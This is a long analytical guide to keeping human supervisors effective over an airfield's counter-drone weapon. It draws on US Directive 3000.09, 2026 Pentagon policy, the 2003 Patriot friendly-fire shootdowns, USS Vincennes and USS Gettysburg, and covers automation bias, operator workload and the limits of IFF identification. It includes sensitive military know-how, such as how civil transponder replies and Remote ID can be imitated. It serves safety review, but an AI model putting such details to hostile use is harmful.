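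If the return depends on the number of tracks, its limit should be lower than the limit for switching, so that the system doesn't change mode every time a drone falls. For example, it could switch at eight tracks and return when there are fewer than four. Debris that shows up as new tracks could still keep the count high long after the attack is over, which is another reason to have a time limit. The screen must also show plainly which mode is active, because an operator who believes that every shot is waiting for approval has no reason to reach for the stop control when the system is already firing by itself.

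### The American rule

The main American policy on these choices is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It has no general requirement that a person approve each shot, and it does not define "appropriate".

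Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the directive for leaving key terms ambiguous and for allowing waivers of senior review. The first complaint is fair, though a fixed rule that a person must approve every target would leave the airfield undefended against most of a 30-drone attack. Because the terms are ambiguous, a reviewer cannot tell from the directive whether 1.9 s of attention per target is appropriate, so the airfield has to settle this in its own specification.

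Under the definitions, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify targets, rank the selected ones and decide when to fire. This division of tasks between operator and software is close to the split between reversible and irreversible steps. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a type of aircraft does not. The airfield's system is therefore semi-autonomous if the operator approves "these 30 tracks", but autonomous if the operator approves "any small drone from the east".

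A veto makes the system an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon, as long as people can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". They could hardly do that with a quarter of a second per drone.

Autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The local-defence exception waives both approvals for operator-supervised systems that protect an installation with people in it, or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft, against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The weapon may provide this defence over a network from another location, but it may target only equipment. The requirement for human judgement still applies.

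Thirty drones heading for the airfield fit this description well. A single slow drone detected 10 km away probably does not, because the operator has more than two and a half minutes to decide. A pre-authorised system with nobody at the console falls outside the exception because nobody is supervising it. A crewed helicopter still counts as "materiel", so the airfield needs its own rule against firing at crewed aircraft.

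The Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. Adding a veto mode to the airfield's system would end that exemption, even if nobody ever switched to it. To avoid that review, the system would then have to qualify for the exemption for local defence.

### What changed in 2026

Permission to fire comes from orders and rules of engagement, not from an exemption from review. In 2021 the Pentagon said its counter-drone crews lacked the authority to take the human out of the loop, although the 2012 directive then in force already had a similar exemption for local defence.

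The current policy is harder to establish. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still dated the latest update to January 2023. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, ordered a new version within 90 days and annual reviews after that. A week after the order, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgement over the use of force. The 90 days ran out in early September.

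The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version of its 2023 directive by December 2026. That is only weak evidence that nothing has changed, because it approved a new targeting doctrine in April without telling the public. The 2023 text is probably still the version to use, but anyone writing a specification should check the Pentagon's directives website before relying on it.

The April doctrine, which Bloomberg describes in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, foresees a move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also raises the possibility that future warfare will require completely autonomous systems. But a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.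 Phalanx selects and strikes targets in its autonomous mode, so the second claim can be true only if Phalanx doesn't count as AI.

Later in the year the Pentagon issued a memorandum to get counter-drone systems into use faster. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported a corrected version in November. The Pentagon's announcement, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, sets a general target of 10 days for legal reviews but leaves the existing rules for operational use unchanged. The memorandum therefore gave crews no new authority to remove the human from the loop, though they may have gained it through orders that are not public.

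Congress may settle part of the question. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The provision was still a proposal in June. If it becomes law, it will be harder to change than the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself.

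### Is a person too slow?

The Cipher Brief article argues that requiring human approval can lose a fight. Software can cut the time for observing and orienting almost to nothing, but it cannot speed up the person who decides, so an opponent who removes that person completes the loop orders of magnitude faster. The article's figures come from computer security. According to one industry tracker, the average time between the disclosure of a software weakness and the first attack that uses it fell to a year in about 2021, a month in 2025 and a day in 2026. A defender who has a person review every repair may well be too late.

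The argument applies only partly to an airfield. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* cites a *New York Times* investigation according to which operators directed the drone to the station, but AI then selected the specific target, apparently some propane tanks. If that is right, no person made the attacker's final choice. But a drone that selects its own target arrives no sooner than a piloted one, so an airfield's defenders have the same amount of time to respond.

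Human approval leaves the airfield with a queue of targets waiting for review. The opponent's decision speed would matter more if the attackers changed course in response to the interceptors, because each change could force the defence to decide again.

Rivals might also agree to keep people involved. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that rely on AI, according to Sky News Arabia's *تفاهم أميركي صيني.. هل يمنع الآلة من اتخاذ قرار القتل؟*. But he gave no written text and no means of verification. The agreement also seems to rule out independent AI decisions only in "major" military operations, and using a single interceptor over an airfield would hardly count as one.

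The article's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that there is little point in using a machine if a reviewer has to repeat its work, but a reviewer who doesn't repeat it may add little. It cites reporting by +972 Magazine and Local Call that Israeli operators under pressure approved targets from a system called Lavender faster than they could meaningfully check them. It also cites a Microsoft programme, exposed by ProPublica, in which American "escorts" put through code changes for engineers in China, often without understanding them. Approval of this kind causes delay without adding safety. Neither case involves air defence, and the article gives no figures for how many errors the reviewers caught or missed, but the same problem could plausibly arise wherever people have to approve decisions faster than they can assess them.

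Human review is worth the delay if the operator has a source of information separate from the software. For example, an operator who has heard about the engineers' lost drone can refuse the shot without repeating the radar processing. If the console shows only the software's own label, the airfield should either improve the console or acknowledge that the system is autonomous and set its limits accordingly. The Cipher Brief article recommends much the same choice.

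Time can also be gained elsewhere in the loop. Group approval takes 20 s, and one extra kilometre of detection range provides that much time against drones flying at 50 m/s. An airfield that can afford the better radar has little reason to replace a person's judgement about the actual objects in the sky with a judgement made that morning about objects of that kind.

When rain or a hill hides the drones until they are 2.5 km away, better radar does not help, and the commander must already have decided whether a wrong shot or a hit on the airfield would be worse. Pre-authorising fire for that case is reasonable if the airfield is closed to traffic and no friendly drones are flying. If an airliner is on approach, it may be better to hold fire, sound the alarm and accept the damage.

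## Keeping a supervisor able to intervene

Unless the airfield relies wholly on pre-authorisation, someone has to notice a wrong shot in time to prevent it. American Patriot crews had that job during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Acting more or less as the Army had trained them, they shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

Patriot is a ground-based missile system with two modes: semi-automatic, which keeps a human in the loop, and automatic, which leaves a human on the loop as a supervisor. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Army air defence for more than 35 years and watched crews come to rely on the automatic mode. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that engineers adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft, where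 objects are much easier to confuse. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews to leave the automatic mode off. Crews turned it on in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to work through each step, and the Army came out of the war with great confidence in it.

### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot crew shot down the second of two Tornados returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait early on 23 March 2003. The pilot had just begun to descend and was at nearly 18,000 ft. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when they saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar signals, heading straight for them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. The track now met every criterion for a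 hostile missile and the rules allowed them to defend themselves, so they fired, killing both men in the Tornado instantly.

The software had compared the aircraft's flight path with stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles. The criteria covered missiles from around the world and were so broad that a Tornado starting its approach met them. The British inquiry called for much tighter criteria, based on the weapons Iraq was thought to have.

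The battery crew could stop the software from firing, but they had almost no information with which to contradict it. The Tornado did not answer the IFF query because its equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft also used, though a power failure might well have disabled that mode too. Battalion headquarters might have been able to tell the battery crew that a friendly aircraft was returning, but the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

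The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about a minute to act, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than 10 s, though the two may have started counting at different points. The longer figure makes the accident look more avoidable, because the inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had held fire while its flight path changed. The crew had no way of knowing that, and waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile.

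US Central Command found that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, called the crew inexperienced, but the British inquiry called them fully trained. Both may be accurate. Hawley quotes the Army's own board of inquiry, which considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

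### The F/A-18

On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot who was flying his F/A-18 back to its carrier from central Iraq. The two public accounts of how this happened conflict.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays Central Command's summary of the shootdown. One Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which entered it as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for it. Each report made the operators at all three posts more confident that the others were right. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

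Hawley's *Patriot Wars* reports that the missile track was false, caused by electromagnetic interference between radars. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had wanted a second look before any shot, so they kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. When the false track appeared, the tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired by itself. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile and, with none there, homed in on the F/A-18.

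Central Command's official version reached the public as a short summary that did not explain how operators mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile. Hawley, who led the Army laboratory's work on the shootdowns, offers an explanation, but his earlier report describes the aircraft itself as misclassified. It's hard to choose between the two versions without the full investigation.

The airfield's screen should show which sensor each confirmation came from, because three posts that agree provide little extra assurance if they all rely on the same radar returns, processed by the same software. Lifting a hold should never also give permission to fire. If the airfield's operator releases the launch boxes from standby, the system should still require approval for each track or group that had been waiting.

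The Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight. Central Command eventually announced that it would not discipline anyone.

In a third friendly-fire incident involving Patriot, an American F-16 fired on a battery. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reported that the crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover, and that the system had targeted the F-16 as an enemy. A CBS account of a reporter's time with the Patriot battery, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes operators wondering which of the ballistic missiles on their screens were real, because some did not exist. This suggests that some operators doubted the software.

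### Two in eleven, or two in 41,000

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's overall performance in the war. Up to 40 American fire units and 22 from allied countries took part, each made up of one battery's radar, control station and launchers. They engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and no missile caused damage or casualties. During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

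Hawley gives a fratricide rate of 18%, which is two of the 11 engagements by American units. With so few engagements, one shootdown fewer would have made the rate 10%, and one more would have made it 25%. Measured against sorties, the rate was about one in 20,000. The 18% is how often a decision to fire was wrong, while the one in 20,000 is the risk to a pilot on one flight. A supplier will probably prefer to quote the lower rate, but the 18% is more useful for reviewing the supervisor's job, because the supervisor has to catch wrong decisions to fire.

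The Defense Science Board found that crews ran the system mostly on automatic and that the Army had trained them to trust its software. The board accepted that defending against heavy missile attacks would require this design. But friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. With millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, even a very rare error was likely to occur. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

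In Iraq, automation probably stopped nine missiles out of nine, and slower crews might have stopped fewer. But the Army had no way to run the system quickly against ballistic missiles and cautiously against everything else. In Hawley's view, the central defect was that automatic mode was nearly all or nothing, and operators had few chances to influence an engagement once it had begun. At the airfield, the operator should be able to exclude one track or one sector from automatic fire without switching off the defence everywhere else.

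### Vigilance and training

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that expecting such vigilance may be unrealistic. People find it hard to watch a screen closely for hours when nothing unusual happens, and they check less after a long run of correct results. Someone who has only been watching also needs time to understand the situation before they can act sensibly, so they spend much of the minute catching up.

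Suppose the airfield's software flags one hostile track a month, and one flag in 50 is wrong. An operator who is on duty a third of the time sees four flags a year and can expect one wrong flag in about 12 years. Few people stay in the job that long, so operators will have to learn about the software's mistakes in training.

Patriot training did little to prepare crews to intervene. According to Hawley's 2007 report, operational tests had already shown that the software misclassified tracks, but the findings did not reach crew training or procedures. The culture was to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Crews practised fixed drills and passed when they could perform them, although the drills did not cover what to do when a symbol was wrong. After 1991 the Army cut training time, reduced the experience of its crews and tended to put inexperienced people in key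 positions. According to an Army lessons-learned briefing obtained by Government Executive, Patriot officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to follow aircraft.

Hawley has a stake in this diagnosis, because he warned against automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper and the Army ignored it. But the Army's board also criticised the drills, and the Defense Science Board also criticised the trust in software, so the diagnosis doesn't rest on him alone. It is less clear how much difference better training would have made. A better-trained Patriot crew might have questioned the symbol before shooting down the Tornado, but with no IFF reply and poor communications, they might not have got an answer in time.

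### What the Army changed

After a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. They needed specific permission from an Air Force controller, which Hawley considers impractical against ballistic missiles because there is often no time to ask. The batteries fired no more missiles in that war, but no more Iraqi missiles came either, so nobody found out what harm the restriction would have done. The Air Force still held the authority to fire in 2017.

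The Army also added oversight to engagement decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen the training much, and it kept moving people out of the job before they had mastered it. Hawley thinks perhaps the most important change was accepting that the system can be wrong.

In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software together with a larger battalion command post, because it reasoned that two people in a van could no longer manage engagements alone. Hawley, whose team evaluated the human side of the test, reports that simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network links, were still far too frequent. The crews had attended the planned training events but had not reached the required performance. The Army's evaluators concluded that the current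 training standard did not prepare operators for the demands of the new software, but the request to release it barely addressed the problem. *Patriot Wars* reports that similar incidents still occurred in tests a decade later, particularly when events departed from the script.

Poorly prepared crews could have made any arrangement fail, so the test does not show that extra oversight is useless. It does give the airfield reason to be sceptical of a supplier who answers every question about operator error by promising training later.

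### USS Vincennes

Having people make the decisions would not necessarily prevent failures like Patriot's. On 3 July 1988, people aboard the American cruiser USS Vincennes decided to fire and shot down Iran Air 655.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes a ship that was fighting Iranian boats with one gun out of action and turning so hard that it heeled over. The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, and flew towards the ship. It was in the air for seven minutes. The captain had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire, several times as long as a Patriot crew or the airfield's operator would have.

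A crew member picked up an IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner wasn't sending that code. The reply may have come from another aircraft, because the operator had to move the queried area manually to follow the target. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 label. The officer who relayed tactical information reported that the aircraft was losing altitude 20 to 30 s before the captain decided to fire. In fact it was climbing, and it was above 13,000 ft when the missiles left the ship. Three colleagues supported the report, though investigators could not tell whether they had reached that view independently.

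Aegis, the ship's combat system, had recorded the altitude correctly. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose review accompanies the investigation, still doubted that the altitude report alone had determined the captain's decision. He reasoned that the aircraft was approaching, that it had not answered repeated warnings, and that the captain had good reason to connect it with the gunfight. Crowe may be right, but he was not a neutral judge. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that he had initially told the public himself that the airliner was diving.

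A human decision under time pressure is therefore not a safeguard in itself. On the Vincennes, the sensor data was correct, but it reached the captain through colleagues who already expected an attack. Crowe recommended that the ship's large display show whether a contact was ascending or descending, so that the captain would not depend on someone reading out numbers. The equivalent at the airfield would be to show clearly whether an object is approaching, turning away or landing.

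People made similar mistakes in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. U.S. Fleet Forces Command (2025) released the investigation a year later. Gettysburg had operated with its carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days and took no part in planning that day's strikes, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The Navy also blamed a lack of "forceful backup", its term for colleagues challenging a decision that looks wrong. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that a volley of Houthi drones and missiles had come earlier than the crew expected, which added to their strain. The airfield would run a similar risk if a relief operator had not seen the flying programme.

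### Automation bias and how to measure it

Hawley separates two effects of automation bias. Operators monitor less closely and fail to notice a problem, or they look at the problem and follow the machine's recommendation anyway. Both become more likely when operators lose situational awareness, the ability to perceive what is around them, understand it and anticipate what will happen next. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado saw a symbol that the software had already interpreted for them.

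Concern about over-trust now extends well beyond air defence crews. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with a former Pentagon official who oversaw the rewriting of Directive 3000.09, presents generals who over-trust their dashboards as a greater danger than killer drones. That opinion concerns commanders with hours to think, whereas an operator with 8 s has less opportunity to question what the screen shows but also a simpler decision to make.

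Operators can also trust a machine too little. Hawley expects people who insist on controlling every step to be overwhelmed in a saturation attack, and he supports a high level of automation for such attacks. The aim is for operators to know when the software is reliable, so that they rely on it then and question it otherwise.

Accidents cannot show how common automation bias is, because no one investigates a crew that blindly trusts a correct label. The airfield could measure it with its own operators. Suppose, for illustration, that a trainer prepares 1,000 recorded tracks that the software labelled hostile, 20 of which are actually friendly. Half the operators see the label from the start, and the other half see it only after judging the camera picture, flight path and flight list. If the second group identifies 14 of the friendly tracks and the first only 5, seeing the label first is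 probably suppressing the operators' judgement, and the console should show the evidence before the label.

The overall score would hide this. An operator who approves everything is right 98% of the time. One who catches five friendly tracks but also refuses 30 real attackers is right only 95.5% of the time, which looks worse than having no operator. Whether that operator is worth keeping depends on which aircraft were saved and what damage the 30 drones would have done. A commander might well let more drones hit an empty runway to save one crewed helicopter, but would not let more hit a barracks. The trainer should therefore report the two kinds of error separately.

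Vigilance needs a different test, because people pay attention when they know they are being tested. The trainer could insert a few of the tracks into ordinary watches, on a console that cannot launch anything, and compare how operators respond in the first hour and the last. Even this test will probably overstate their vigilance somewhat, because operators who see a false track every week will expect more errors than the software normally makes.

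### How many robots can one person supervise?

Researchers who study the control of several robots use a simple estimate called fan-out:

**fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1**

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it when it requires attention. If a robot can work alone for 60 s and needs 15 s of attention each time, the fan-out, or number of robots one operator can handle, is 60 / 15 + 1 = 5. After dealing with the first robot, the operator has just enough time to deal with four others before the first needs attention again.

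At that point, five robots at 15 s each fill the operator's whole 75 s cycle, leaving no time to use the telephone, check the radar picture or reconsider a decision. The operator also needs time to reorient when returning to a robot. If that adds 5 s to each interaction, the fan-out falls to four.

The formula also assumes that the robots need attention at different times, but in an attack those times will overlap. If all 20 of the airfield's interceptors needed 15 s of attention at once, the last would wait 285 s, but the drones reach the keep-out range 80 s after detection. For one operator to supervise 20 interceptors by this formula, each would have to work alone for 285 s at a time or need only about 3 s of attention. Neglect time also varies with the situation. An interceptor that can circle safely for minutes in quiet conditions may need a decision within seconds when a light aircraft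 appears behind its target.

A more basic problem with using fan-out to justify a crew size is that it estimates how many robots a person can keep working, not how many wrong shots that person will catch. A designer can raise the estimate by making the robots more independent. The formula also ignores the time an operator may need, after looking away from a robot, to work out what it has been doing before overruling it. Fan-out is still useful as an upper limit, because an operator with more robots than the formula allows is not supervising them individually. A number below the limit is much weaker evidence that the supervision is adequate.

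At the airfield, the supervisor's workload depends more on the targets than on the interceptors. A single ambiguous track takes the supervisor's full attention, while twenty interceptors that steer themselves may need almost none.

### What a reviewer should ask

The best way to review a display is to have the supplier replay a friendly aircraft labelled as an attacker, and check whether anything on the screen apart from the label would help an operator object. Useful information includes which criteria the track met, whether an IFF query failed or was never sent, and what the object was doing before the label appeared. According to *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), Patriot first detected the Tornado before its descent and classified it as a missile afterwards. If that order is right, a short history of the track might have shown that the object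 was behaving like an aircraft until a moment earlier. McCarthy also requires another means of identification in case the main one fails. At the airfield, that could be as simple as a direct line to the tower, provided someone there can answer in time for the operator to intervene.

The reviewer should ask how many wrong labels each operator has faced, how many they caught, and how long ago, since training records often list courses attended instead. Some exercises should include surprises, as the Defense Science Board recommended for Patriot. In those exercises, both refusing a shot at a friendly aircraft and approving a shot at a real attacker in time should count as successes. If operators leave after a few months, the airfield needs to know how many experienced ones remain on each watch.

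Workload depends on everything else the operator has to do. At Tower 22 the watch team was following a friendly drone home when the hostile one appeared, and the captain of the Vincennes was also fighting boats. The reviewer should ask who answers the telephone, talks to the tower and watches returning interceptors while the operator is judging targets. If the operator does these jobs too, they probably don't really have 8 s to review a target. The watch should be short enough that operators test about as well in the last hour as in the first, and a relief operator should read the day's flights before taking over.

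Operators must be able to use their right to refuse a shot without fearing punishment from their commanders. An operator who wrongly holds fire may have let a drone hit a barracks, while one who approves a mistaken shot can cite the software and the rules. The Patriot crew that killed the Tornado's airmen had followed every rule, and no investigator found them negligent. Unless commanders say otherwise in advance, approving is safer for the operator's career. The airfield's orders should state that an operator may refuse any shot on reasonable doubt without permission, and that an honest refusal will not be punished even if the drone gets through. A reviewer can check whether operators believe this by asking them, without their commander in the room, when one of them last refused a shot in an exercise and what happened afterwards.

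## Telling friendly and civilian aircraft from attackers

An operator has grounds to refuse a shot only if something suggests that the object is not an attacker. The evidence can come from identification friend or foe (IFF) replies, positions that friendly aircraft report over a data link, the object's path and speed, its appearance on radar and camera, and the list of expected flights. Any of these can be wrong, and several can fail at the same time.

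### What an IFF reply proves

A transponder, a small radio on the aircraft, sends the coded reply to an IFF query. The software calculates the aircraft's distance from the reply's delay and its bearing from the direction of the defender's antenna, so it can match the reply to the nearest track. Military transponders encrypt the exchange with keys that change regularly, so a correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. Civil transponders don't encrypt their replies, so an attacker who buys one can send the same reply as an airliner.

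Despite its name, identification friend or foe (IFF) identifies only friends. An object that doesn't reply may be an attacker, or it may be a friend whose transponder is broken, switched off or loaded with expired keys. An aircraft's own wing can block its antenna in a turn, and replies from several aircraft can overlap. Airliners don't carry military keys. Sometimes the defender's equipment is at fault, because it isn't transmitting properly or isn't displaying the replies.

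Suppose 98% of friendly aircraft answer correctly and no attacker does. An attacker is then 50 times as likely to be silent as a friendly aircraft. But if there are 1,000 friendly flights for every attacker, 20 friendly aircraft will be silent for each silent attacker, so a silent object is still 20 times as likely to be friendly as hostile. If the defender's own set breaks down, every object seems silent, and silence is worthless as evidence.

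The airfield can at least detect a failure in its own IFF interrogator by putting a test transponder on the control tower and querying it every few seconds. If the transponder stops replying, the console should replace "no reply" with "IFF not working" on every track, because an operator will probably read "no reply" as a fact about the object.

A reply can mislead too. The software, or a person, may attach it to the wrong object, as probably happened on the Vincennes.

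### Position reports, flight paths and cameras

Many military aircraft also report their own positions over a data link such as Link 16, the network that connects American and allied ships and aircraft. A poor connection can delay these reports. A jet flying at 250 m/s covers 2.5 km in 10 s, so a report that is 10 s old puts it 2.5 km from its radar echo. The software may then show two objects, a friend where the jet used to be and an unknown where it is now.

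Friendly and civilian aircraft coming in to land fly towards the airfield, as attackers do. Speed doesn't separate them well either. A propeller drone at 50 m/s is about as fast as many light aircraft, and a subsonic cruise missile is about as fast as a cruising airliner. Rules based on path and speed work better far from the runway than close to it, where a friendly aircraft on approach may fly the same way an attacker would.

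The strength of a radar echo depends on the object's size, material and angle, so a small drone seen head-on can look like a bird, and a decoy with a reflector can look like a much larger object. Some radars can detect the flicker that turning propeller blades add to an echo, which helps to tell a drone from a bird but not a hostile drone from a friendly one.

Once radar data has been used to point a camera at an object, the camera provides evidence that doesn't depend on the radar's classification. If the camera's picture is 2° wide and 1,920 pixels across (again illustrative), a drone with a 2.5 m wingspan covers about 34 pixels at 4 km, enough to make out a shape. A hobby drone 35 cm wide covers about five pixels at that distance and looks like a dot. Rain, haze and darkness make both drones harder to see.

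Operators use the flight list to see which friendly aircraft to expect. The list becomes inaccurate if plans change after it is printed, and it leaves out hobby pilots and light aircraft that are lost. An object that is not on the list is unexpected, but that alone does not make it hostile.

A reviewer should count how many separate sources confirm an aircraft's identity. If the same radar measured its path, speed and radar signature, those measurements together count as one confirmation.

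### Small drones

Most of this evidence comes from systems designed for aircraft with pilots on board, and it works poorly for small drones. Many carry no transponder, and U.S. federal rules generally forbid small commercial drones from using air traffic transponders without permission, because large numbers of them could crowd the frequency. Most must instead broadcast their identity and position by a radio signal called Remote ID. The signal isn't encrypted, so an attacker can imitate it, and its range is short, so a defender may not receive it until the drone is very close.

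Small drones normally don't broadcast their identity, whether they are friendly, hostile or civilian. Their appearance is not much more helpful. Both armies in Ukraine have flown the same commercial models, so even a perfect camera picture would show the manufacturer but not the owner.

The airfield can do more to identify its own drones, by giving each interceptor an encrypted beacon and counting how many are out. But an interceptor that loses its link on the way home is small, inbound and radio-silent, just like an attacker. With 20 interceptors and 30 attackers in the air, two in every five drones are friendly. Having returning interceptors land at a separate site a few kilometres away would keep them off the approach to the airfield, but someone would have to go and collect them.

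If one interceptor drone destroys another by mistake, nobody is killed directly, but the defence loses two machines and may let two attackers through. An acceptance test should count such losses separately from the loss of a crewed helicopter.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even good evidence produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. The proportion depends on the base rate, meaning how common attackers are among everything the system looks at:

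**share of alarms that are false = friends × misflag rate / (friends × misflag rate + attackers × catch rate)**

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 99% of missiles as attackers (its catch rate) and wrongly labels 0.1% of friendly aircraft as attackers (its misflag rate). These rates are illustrative, but the table's top row uses the traffic that Patriot units faced in Iraq in 2003.

| Traffic | Attackers flagged | Friends flagged | Share of alarms that are false |
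|---|---|---|---|
| 9 missiles, 41,000 friendly flights | 8.9 | 41 | 82% |
| 30 attackers, 3 friends | 29.7 | 0.003 | 0.01% |
| 30 attackers, 3 friends, with a fault that misflags half of friends | 29.7 | 1.5 | 4.8% |

In the Iraqi traffic, a crew that fired at every alarm would hit far more friendly aircraft than missiles. In the raid on the airfield, the same software would wrongly flag a friendly aircraft about once in 330 raids, because the mix of friendly aircraft and missiles is different.

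The bottom row is the dangerous case because its errors are easy to miss. More than 95% of the alarms are correct, so an operator who checked a handful would probably find nothing wrong, yet each friendly aircraft has an even chance of being labelled an attacker. If the 20 interceptors picked their targets at random from the 31 or so flagged tracks, about one of them would go after a friendly aircraft. The average also doesn't show that several friendly aircraft can be mislabelled together. A broken transponder affects one aircraft, but a broken IFF set on the ground can affect all three at once.

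Faults also matter when traffic is light. If the 41,000 flights were spread evenly over 30 days, a fault that wrongly flagged half of friendly aircraft for one hour would produce about 28 false alarms, more than two-thirds of the number the system produces in a whole month when it works properly.

A stricter setting helps in the Iraqi traffic but not in the raid. Suppose the supplier can reduce wrong flags to one in 100,000 aircraft, but the software then catches only 90% of attackers. In the Iraqi traffic, false alarms fall from 41 to fewer than one, while the defence misses about one of the nine missiles, where it previously missed almost none. In the raid, it misses three drones instead of 0.3, and friendly aircraft were already at little risk. This difference is the best argument for White's proposal to accept less certainty in heavy fighting. The argument holds only while the identification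 equipment works, and heavy fighting puts the most strain on equipment and crews.

A supplier's misflag rate also needs a unit, such as per flight or per assessment. The calculation treats 0.1% as the chance per flight. If the software reassesses each track every second and the 0.1% applies to each assessment, an aircraft that stays on the screen for an hour has a 97% chance of at least one wrong flag, assuming independent errors. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure would be lower.

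### USS Gettysburg

The cruiser USS Gettysburg had several ways to identify aircraft but lost most of them in one night. Between 11.25 and 11.26 pm GMT on 21 December 2024 (22 December in the Red Sea), it fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times, which drew on the Navy's investigation.

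The crew of the leading jet saw the missile launch and assumed it was meant for a Houthi drone. Then it turned towards them, and they ejected before it hit. The second crew saw the explosion and another missile heading towards them. Their pilot lit the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them, TWZ reports.

The cruiser's IFF had been failing intermittently. Sailors told investigators that it showed old replies, did not display some encrypted ones and did not always match replies with tracks. Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks and was down that evening from about 6 pm until just after 9 pm. Because a helicopter was landing on the cruiser, the crew reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar until shortly before the shots. The radar aircraft overhead also had trouble with its radar.

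The sailors on watch did not know that IFF wasn't working, so they had no reason to discount a missing reply. Air Force Times quotes the investigators as describing an "expectation and false belief" that the two systems were working properly.

The flight list had failed too. The air wing's air defence briefing had not reached every unit involved, and nobody with overall responsibility for air defence had fully approved it. When the Houthis struck back sooner than expected, commanders reassigned strike jets to hunt drones and missiles, which surprised the cruiser's captain so much that he telephoned his superiors. Later, people on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, so the crew in effect set the number of friends in the calculation to zero when at least three were still in the air. The software or the crew had reasonably labelled the two jets "unknown", but with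 no friendly aircraft thought to be flying, an unknown object approaching the carrier was almost certain to be judged an attacker.

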